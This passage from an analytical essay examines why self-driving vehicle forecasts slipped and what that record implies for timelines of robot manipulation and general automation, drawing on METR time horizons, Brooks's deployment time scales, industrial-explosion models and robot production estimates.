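Most of the missed deadlines came before 2022 and 2023, when investors became much less willing to fund self-driving companies and several developers closed or gave up. Agrawal and colleagues list 23 company forecasts that had failed by September 2022, 21 of them for 2021 or earlier. Tesla and Waymo also took longer than expected despite having plenty of money.

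Lack of money better explains why some promises were never kept at all, but it can also result from slow progress. A company whose software is two years late may run out of money before it can finish. Starsky's $20 million funding round collapsed in November 2019, well before interest rates rose. Seltz-Axmacher blamed disappointment with AI, along with a trucking recession and weak share offerings by technology companies.

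Companies also had financial reasons to promise early dates. Among the forecasts gathered by Agrawal and colleagues, the median company forecast was 4.5 years for private vehicles and 3.5 years for taxi and delivery services, while the median in research articles and reports was about six years. Financial incentives may therefore have made company forecasts a year or two more optimistic, but people outside the industry were too optimistic as well. This comparison is only a rough test of the effect of incentives, because the outsiders probably got some of their information from company announcements.

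Elon Musk may have understood the technical problem better than his promises implied. *Machine learning limits?* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2016) quotes an article about a meeting he had with Goldman Sachs analysts in early 2016. The analysts left with the impression that he thought self-driving needed 99.999 percent accuracy and that machine learning was reaching 80 or 90 percent. Going from 90 to 99.999 percent means cutting the error rate tenfold four times. If each cut took two years, that would have taken until 2024. Yet when he promised a coast-to-coast drive that October, he allowed only 14 months. One drive needs less reliability than a taxi service, and the account of the meeting is second-hand, but it suggests that his error wasn't mainly due to ignorance of the accuracy required.

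Incentives also affect what companies work on. While Starsky worked on safety engineering that didn't impress investors, its competitors added features such as automatic lane changes, according to Gizmodo Australia. A new feature makes a better demonstration than a tenfold cut in the failure rate, which a visitor wouldn't notice on a short ride.

### Brooks's four time scales

The largest errors were about how fast services would spread. In 2014 Chris Urmson, then working on Google's cars, predicted that self-driving would be ubiquitous by 2019. Most of the market-share forecasts that Agrawal and colleagues found put automated vehicles at 10 to 25 percent of all vehicles by 2030. Ten percent of American vehicles would be nearly 30 million, about 10,000 times as many as Waymo had at the end of 2025.

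Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that forecasters make such mistakes because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Significant improvements may then appear every six months or so.
- Hype can build within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, and a year later they were on most of the buses that carried AI advertising.
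- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

New robotics techniques can take decades to become practical, but someone who sees a new robot demonstration every six months may expect robots to reach workplaces at the same speed. In 1985, Brooks and, independently, two researchers in Toulouse proposed a way for a robot to correct its map when it returns to a familiar place. Brooks writes in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that the technique took about 30 years to start becoming practical.

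A commenter on the August 2026 essay objected that these cycles seem to be getting shorter, so generative AI might take 10 years where earlier technologies took 20 to 50. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake with every technology he had described. His reply is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the length of the cycles never changes, and he chose the examples himself.

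Patel put a more specific version of the objection to Karpathy. Much of the work on self-driving went into teaching cars to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes, which newer models can already do to some extent. Moving AI into a new job might therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to another city than inventing one. Karpathy agreed that the newer models are more general, but doubted that they remove as much of the work as this comparison implies. He also thought software would spread much faster than anything that has to work in the physical world.

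Even widely adopted software may be used for only a small share of work. Slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put the share of American adults using generative AI at 40 percent, but the share of working hours in which it is used at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent. He argues that slow adoption also slows invention, because developers need to learn from real use, and gives self-driving as an example.

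Brooks has reported one exception to slow deployment. SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches by 38 percent a year for eight years, which he did not foresee and considers very fast for complex hardware. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would take about 29 years to grow from 3,000 cars to 30 million. If it doubled every year, it would take a little over 13 years. Both growth rates are far too slow to reach 30 million by 2030, so the market-share forecasts were wrong even if deployment has become much faster.

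Researchers would have to time the same milestones for several technologies to decide whether the cycles are shortening, because the choice of starting point can easily create an apparent trend. Brooks counts from a 1987 talk about a self-driving car near Munich and gets a wait of 33 years for Waymo's public service in Phoenix. Counting from the start of Google's project in 2009 gives 11 years.

A fairer measure would be the time from the first driverless service to several thousand vehicles. Waymo took a little over five years to reach about 3,000 cars. Kodiak began driverless work in December 2024 and hopes to have 5,000 trucks at the end of 2029, so even if it meets its target, it will have grown only slightly faster than Waymo. If several truck and robot companies reached that size within two or three years and kept growing, Brooks would probably be wrong about hardware. If they stopped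 growing after serving the easiest routes and customers, his account would look stronger.

### Why some forecasts were too late

The march of nines can also explain why some abilities arrived sooner than forecasters expected. A robot has to outrun people only once to show that it can, as one did in Beijing in April 2026, but a delivery company would need robots that could run every day without falling over.

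Running is also much easier to train in simulation than folding a shirt. Forecasters who treated "physical skills" as a single category would have missed that difference.

The economists who doubted in 2004 that computers could drive made another kind of mistake, which was to base their forecast on the limits of one method. They judged the task by how hard it would be to write down the rules, but engineers came to rely on models that learned from examples.

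Some people also overreact to disappointment. In March 2020, as he closed Starsky, Seltz-Axmacher expected about five years to pass before another unmanned highway test, but TuSimple ran one after 21 months. He was too pessimistic about the demonstration, though he was right that a business was much further away.

### Which causes apply to robot hands

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects manipulation to develop differently from driving. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, his median estimate was five years for a robot that could run a household by itself. He accepted that manipulation is in some ways much harder than driving, but said it was easier in manipulation to start with a small job and expand from there.

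His main reason was that mistakes in most robot work do less harm than mistakes in driving. A parent might let a child wash dishes unsupervised, even though a dish could break, but would never let the child learn to drive alone. Most robots can therefore learn on the job, with people correcting or instructing them. The argument doesn't cover work such as lifting frail patients, where a mistake can do serious harm.

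The march of nines still applies to robot manipulation, but each added nine of reliability is useful on its own. A robot that improves from 90 to 99 percent saves its owner labour straight away, whereas a truck that makes the same improvement still needs a driver. The first nines may also come quickly on narrow tasks, as they did for Generalist's robots. Nobody has yet shown that later nines will come as quickly, or that this reliability will carry over to an unfamiliar kitchen.

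Rare situations are easier to discover in manipulation than in driving, but there are probably more of them, since homes vary more than highways do. Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, describes handling such cases and learning from experience as harder than performing one impressive task on camera. Levine thinks the common sense in language models will help, because a robot can guess what a "slippery floor" sign means without falling first. That gives robots a better starting point than cars had in 2009, though they will still need to learn physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

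The work around the robot's main task is likely to cause delays too. Someone has to bring laundry to a folding robot and clear up after a jam, and a factory may have to rearrange its production line. Levine's company and its competitors also have the same incentives as the truck developers because they need investors, so their dates deserve the same doubt.

With people helping the robots, a company can start a service before it saves much labour. Karpathy said robotaxi companies haven't removed the person so much as "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", although he admitted that he didn't know how Waymo's operation worked. With remote operators, a home robot like 1X's NEO can go on sale long before it can do most chores alone. Forecasts of when robots will start work may therefore be more accurate than the truck forecasts were, but forecasts of how much work they will take over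 could be just as wrong.

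## What the record implies for forecasts of general automation

The date of general automation depends on the jobs that take longest to automate, not on the average job. Driving is the best-documented example of a job that has been slow to automate. People who expect general automation to take many decades often cite driving as a precedent, while those who expect general automation soon tend to think driving was unusual.

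### The dispute over self-driving as a precedent

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep itself going if every human died. Machines would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, and repair one another. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

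Lee reasons mainly from self-driving cars and Starship's delivery robots, which carry food on wheels at four miles an hour. He saw the robots on a university campus six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back, rather than the lack of a major invention.

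Andrej Karpathy thinks parts of software engineering resemble driving too. He told Patel that one mistake in production code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. If a careful programmer causes such a disaster once in seven years, an AI system that is just as careful but writes code 100 times as fast will cause one every 26 days.

The usual reply is that most mental work tolerates errors, allows retries and needs no new hardware. Retries help where answers are easy to check. A model that solves a problem in 70 percent of attempts has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts, but someone still has to pick out the correct answer. Automated tests in programming and proof checkers in mathematics probably helped AI advance so quickly in those fields. An error in a tax return may go unnoticed for years, so an AI accountant, like a driverless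 truck, has to get it right the first time.

The point about hardware is good evidence that automation of mental work will spread quickly once AI can do the work, but not that AI will learn to do it sooner. Google's test cars could already steer and brake in 2010. Most of the next decade went into making the software reliable, and hardware mattered more afterwards, when Waymo needed thousands of cars.

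Self-driving is therefore a poor precedent for writing software that tests can check, but a good one for lifting frail patients. Laundry is in between, because a robot can redo a bad fold, but someone has to build and repair the robot. Since general automation includes all of these jobs, the precedent could be wrong about most desk work and still roughly predict when general automation will be complete.

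### METR's comparison of driving and software

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. In 2025, METR compared time horizons for several kinds of mental work and for driving with Tesla's driver-assistance software.

For driving, METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between disengagements from Tesla owners' reports, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If disengagements happen at random, k hours apart on average, the chance of driving for t hours without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is 50 percent when

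t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k.

A car that averages ten hours between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about seven hours.

The driving horizon doubled about every 20 months. For software, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of 8, while one that doubles every six months grows by a factor of about 1,000.

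Time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing about as fast. In one sample of failures, more than 75 percent involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even though the model had often planned the steps correctly. Robots often fail in a similar way, planning well but moving clumsily. The similar growth rates give some reason to think that an ability can start far behind and still improve quickly, although a model can practise clicking much more easily than gripping.

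The driving figure is weak evidence about machines in general because it comes only from Tesla's system, and owners choose when to use it. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate its time horizon.

A 50 percent success rate is also a much less useful standard for a car than for a programming assistant. Human-driven vehicles are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. At METR's assumed speeds, that is 7,500 hours of driving, or a 50 percent horizon of about 5,200 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of one hour takes a little over 12 doublings, or about 21 years at Tesla's rate and still seven years if the horizon doubles every seven months. This overstates the gap, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. But driving took longer partly because a car with a horizon of a few hours still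 needs a driver, while a programming assistant with the same horizon is already valuable.

METR (2026) updated its software figures in January 2026 using a revised set of tasks, and again found a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same update, found faster recent growth of tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

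METR still relies on its 2025 comparison for other domains and expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also cautions that a model with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job. Such a model is closer to a new hire or an outside contractor than to an experienced employee who knows the company.

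### The industrial explosion

Some researchers accept that robots are behind but expect very capable software to close the gap quickly. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, made this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

- AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The whole system could copy itself about once a year.
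- Microscopic machines build things from individual atoms and molecules, and could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* keeps the same stages and argues that this kind of feedback loop is more likely in physical industry than in software.

The tenfold increase in the first stage looks high. A roofer with perfect instructions still lays tiles at roughly the same speed, so most of the gain would have to come from better machines and from moving people into more productive jobs. The last stage depends on technology that nobody has built. The middle stage is the easiest to check, because economists already know roughly what inputs factories need to build more factories.

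*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast physical output would grow if machines could do all the work and production methods stayed as they were in 2017. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Under these assumptions, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

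A version with a single industry shows why growth could be so fast. If producing one unit of output a year takes k units of equipment and buildings, and the economy reinvests a share s of its output, output doubles in

T = (k × ln 2) / s years.

With k = 1.2, the doubling time is 10 months if the economy reinvests everything and 20 months if it reinvests half, which matches Binder's own estimate for that case. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless now because there would be nobody to work in them, but robots would remove that limit.

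Growth would start slowly because today's factories would have to build the first robots. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise to tens of millions a year within a few years.

The calculation is a good answer to the claim that such growth is physically impossible, but it does not forecast when that growth will begin. Binder starts from an AI system that can do any remote job at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that. He argues that such a system could also operate robots, because remote jobs already include real-time control and predicting how objects move.

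Whether that follows depends on how much today's robots are limited by their software and how much by their bodies. Cotra thinks software is the bigger bottleneck. Lee thinks the bodies, especially the hands, are also far from good enough and break down too often. One way to test this is to have a person control the robot, which removes the limits of its software. The results so far give Lee some support. Physical Intelligence's experienced operators folded a shirt with unfamiliar industrial arms in only about 80 percent of attempts, and 1X's operator needed five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. But remote control is awkward and gives the operator little sense of touch, and robots have learned to work faster than their operators. Better software could probably make existing robots much more capable, though not able to do everything a human body can.

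Binder's argument would be stronger if AI were already speeding up robotics research, but there is little public evidence that it is. He mentions that language models can run robot arms and program robot dogs. The best example is probably GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own control programs for simulated household chores. That replaced some of an engineer's work, but it doesn't show how much faster a robotics laboratory progresses when it uses AI agents.

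AI researchers are divided on whether automating research would greatly speed up technological progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was about an even chance that the argument is broadly correct.

### How quickly robots could multiply

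Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, and production had been doubling every six months. If P₀ is production in 2025 and production grows by a factor g each year, the total number built by n years later is

S = P₀ × (g^(n+1) − 1) / (g − 1).

This leaves out the few built before 2025 and assumes none wear out. The table compares the recent trend with growth half as fast, in which production doubles once a year.

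| Year | Built that year, doubling every 12 months | Total built | Built that year, doubling every 6 months | Total built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2027 | 64,000 | 112,000 | 256,000 | 336,000 |
| 2030 | 512,000 | 1 million | 16 million | 22 million |
| 2035 | 16 million | 33 million | 17 billion | 22 billion |

The six-month trend can't last until 2035, because by then there would be more than two robots for every person on Earth. But production in 2026 has stayed fairly close to it. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months, and if the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 2025 estimate, although the two figures come from different sources.

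Denain and Rivière consider the trend in humanoid robots unreliable because it started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, a mature business, doubles only about every eight years, but far more arms than humanoids are already installed. Deloitte expected the number of installed industrial robots to reach 5.5 million by 2026. Better software could make some of these more versatile, but most are fixed in place and many are already in full-time use.

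#### Parts and factories

Reducers are the part most likely to limit humanoid production. These are gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs, and a humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. The slower path in the table reaches that limit in 2030 and the faster one in 2028. Suppliers' existing expansion plans should raise the limit to 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, but hands with many more motors could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

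New factories also take time. A company can build one in six to nine months in China if money is no object, but it usually takes two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Staffing them would be less of a problem, since they would need perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total.

Wartime production is a useful comparison because governments suddenly needed far more of a complicated product. American fighter production grew by 25 percent a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding.

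Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. Based on these comparisons, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. The faster path in the table is therefore too high for 2030, even with a huge rise in demand.

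Ten million humanoids, each doing one person's job, would replace about 0.3 percent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That would make robots a major industry, but production would still have to grow enormously for years to reach general automation. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out the possibility of robots helping to build other robots, which could speed up this later growth.

### Other reasons for delay

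#### Experiments that take real time

More robots make some physical tests faster. At one attempt a minute, 100 robots could make the 30,000 attempts needed to show 99.99 percent reliability in five hours. But they couldn't show in that time that an elbow motor will last five years. Engineers can wear out parts faster in special tests, but those tests may miss faults that develop slowly or only in a customer's building. Even with more intelligent software to analyse the results, 200 driverless trucks would need more than five years to drive 275 million miles.

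Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, restarting the chip factories might take decades, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems will learn quickly by trial and error. Her reply is persuasive for chip factories, which are extremely profitable, but less so for the many small suppliers they depend on.

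#### Jobs that still need people

Binder argues that rapid growth could continue even if machines could not do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is right, but the argument requires fairly reliable robots, because one worker can look after only a few robots that often fail.

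The workers must also be in the right place. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He guesses that a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people for such jobs, though he is unsure of the number. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough, alongside millions of robots.

#### Adoption and regulation

Patel expects AI workers to spread faster than earlier technologies because they could find their own place in the economy, as a skilled immigrant does. Karpathy doubts that such complete workers will suddenly appear. He expects systems that do some things well and fail at others, so employers will have to keep working out what to use them for. The driverless-truck record fits Karpathy's view better, since developers had to arrange repairs, refuelling and roadside help for a machine that could only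 drive. The record is weaker evidence about a system that could also arrange such support itself.

Binder expects adoption to delay an industrial explosion by only a few years, whereas Brooks allows 50 years or more for reshaping an economy. Binder argues that AI workers would enter the economy more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and that people have already adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet.

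Binder also doubts that regulation could prevent an industrial explosion, but his reason is that a state or country that kept robots out would lose business and power to those that allowed them. Trucking partly supports this view. Developers went to Texas while California kept driverless trucks out, but they still couldn't serve California's ports. Regulation may therefore be unable to stop general automation everywhere but still delay it for a long time in particular places and jobs, especially where a mistake could kill someone.

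### What current forecasts include

Forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) often leave out physical work, so their dates are not forecasts of general automation. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI for its panel as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. It could therefore meet the definition while being unable to handle physical objects and too expensive to replace most workers.

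| Forecast | What machines would have to do | Physical work | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | Outperform top professionals at non-physical tasks | Excluded | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | Excluded | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks (2023) | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Included | 2047 |
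| Grace and colleagues, occupations (2023) | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Included | 2116 |
| Cotra | Sustain and expand AI without people | Included | Within 10 years |
| Lee | The same | Included | In 50 years |

The 2050 date is when the experts' median forecast gives AGI a 50 percent chance of having arrived, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert considers that assumption 80 percent likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. Under the same assumption, the median date for a 75 percent chance is 2065, which is about 60 percent overall, so the overall chance probably reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

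The two dates from Grace and colleagues are about 70 years apart, even though they are for almost the same achievement. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so neither date deserves much confidence. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made them think of more obstacles, but Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap.

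The Metaculus question with the model-Ferrari test, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), includes limited physical work. In October 2025, forecasters estimated that the answer would be October 2033. A robot could pass that test long before it could wire a house or work safely as a nurse.

Forecasts about robots can also set a low standard. In mid-2026, forecasters gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). This seems reasonable, since 1X already takes orders for a humanoid at $20,000. But the question covers price and the ability to learn, not how often the robot succeeds or how much help it needs.

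The record suggests moving forecasts of mental work earlier and forecasts of physical work later. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, all four mental milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast, while laundry folding and LEGO assembly are overdue. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may also be underestimating progress on mental work. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030.

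A date for AGI that excludes physical work is therefore more likely to be too late than the panel's medians suggest, while a date that depends on skilled robot hands deserves more caution. The median slippage ratio for the companies' promises, which was at least 1.9, gives a rough test of the second correction. Multiplying Cotra's ten years by 1.9 gives 19 years, close to the 20 that Lee considers the earliest plausible. Cotra's forecast may need a smaller correction because, unlike the companies, she is not trying to raise money for robots. But half of the companies' promises have not come true, so 1.9 may be too low.
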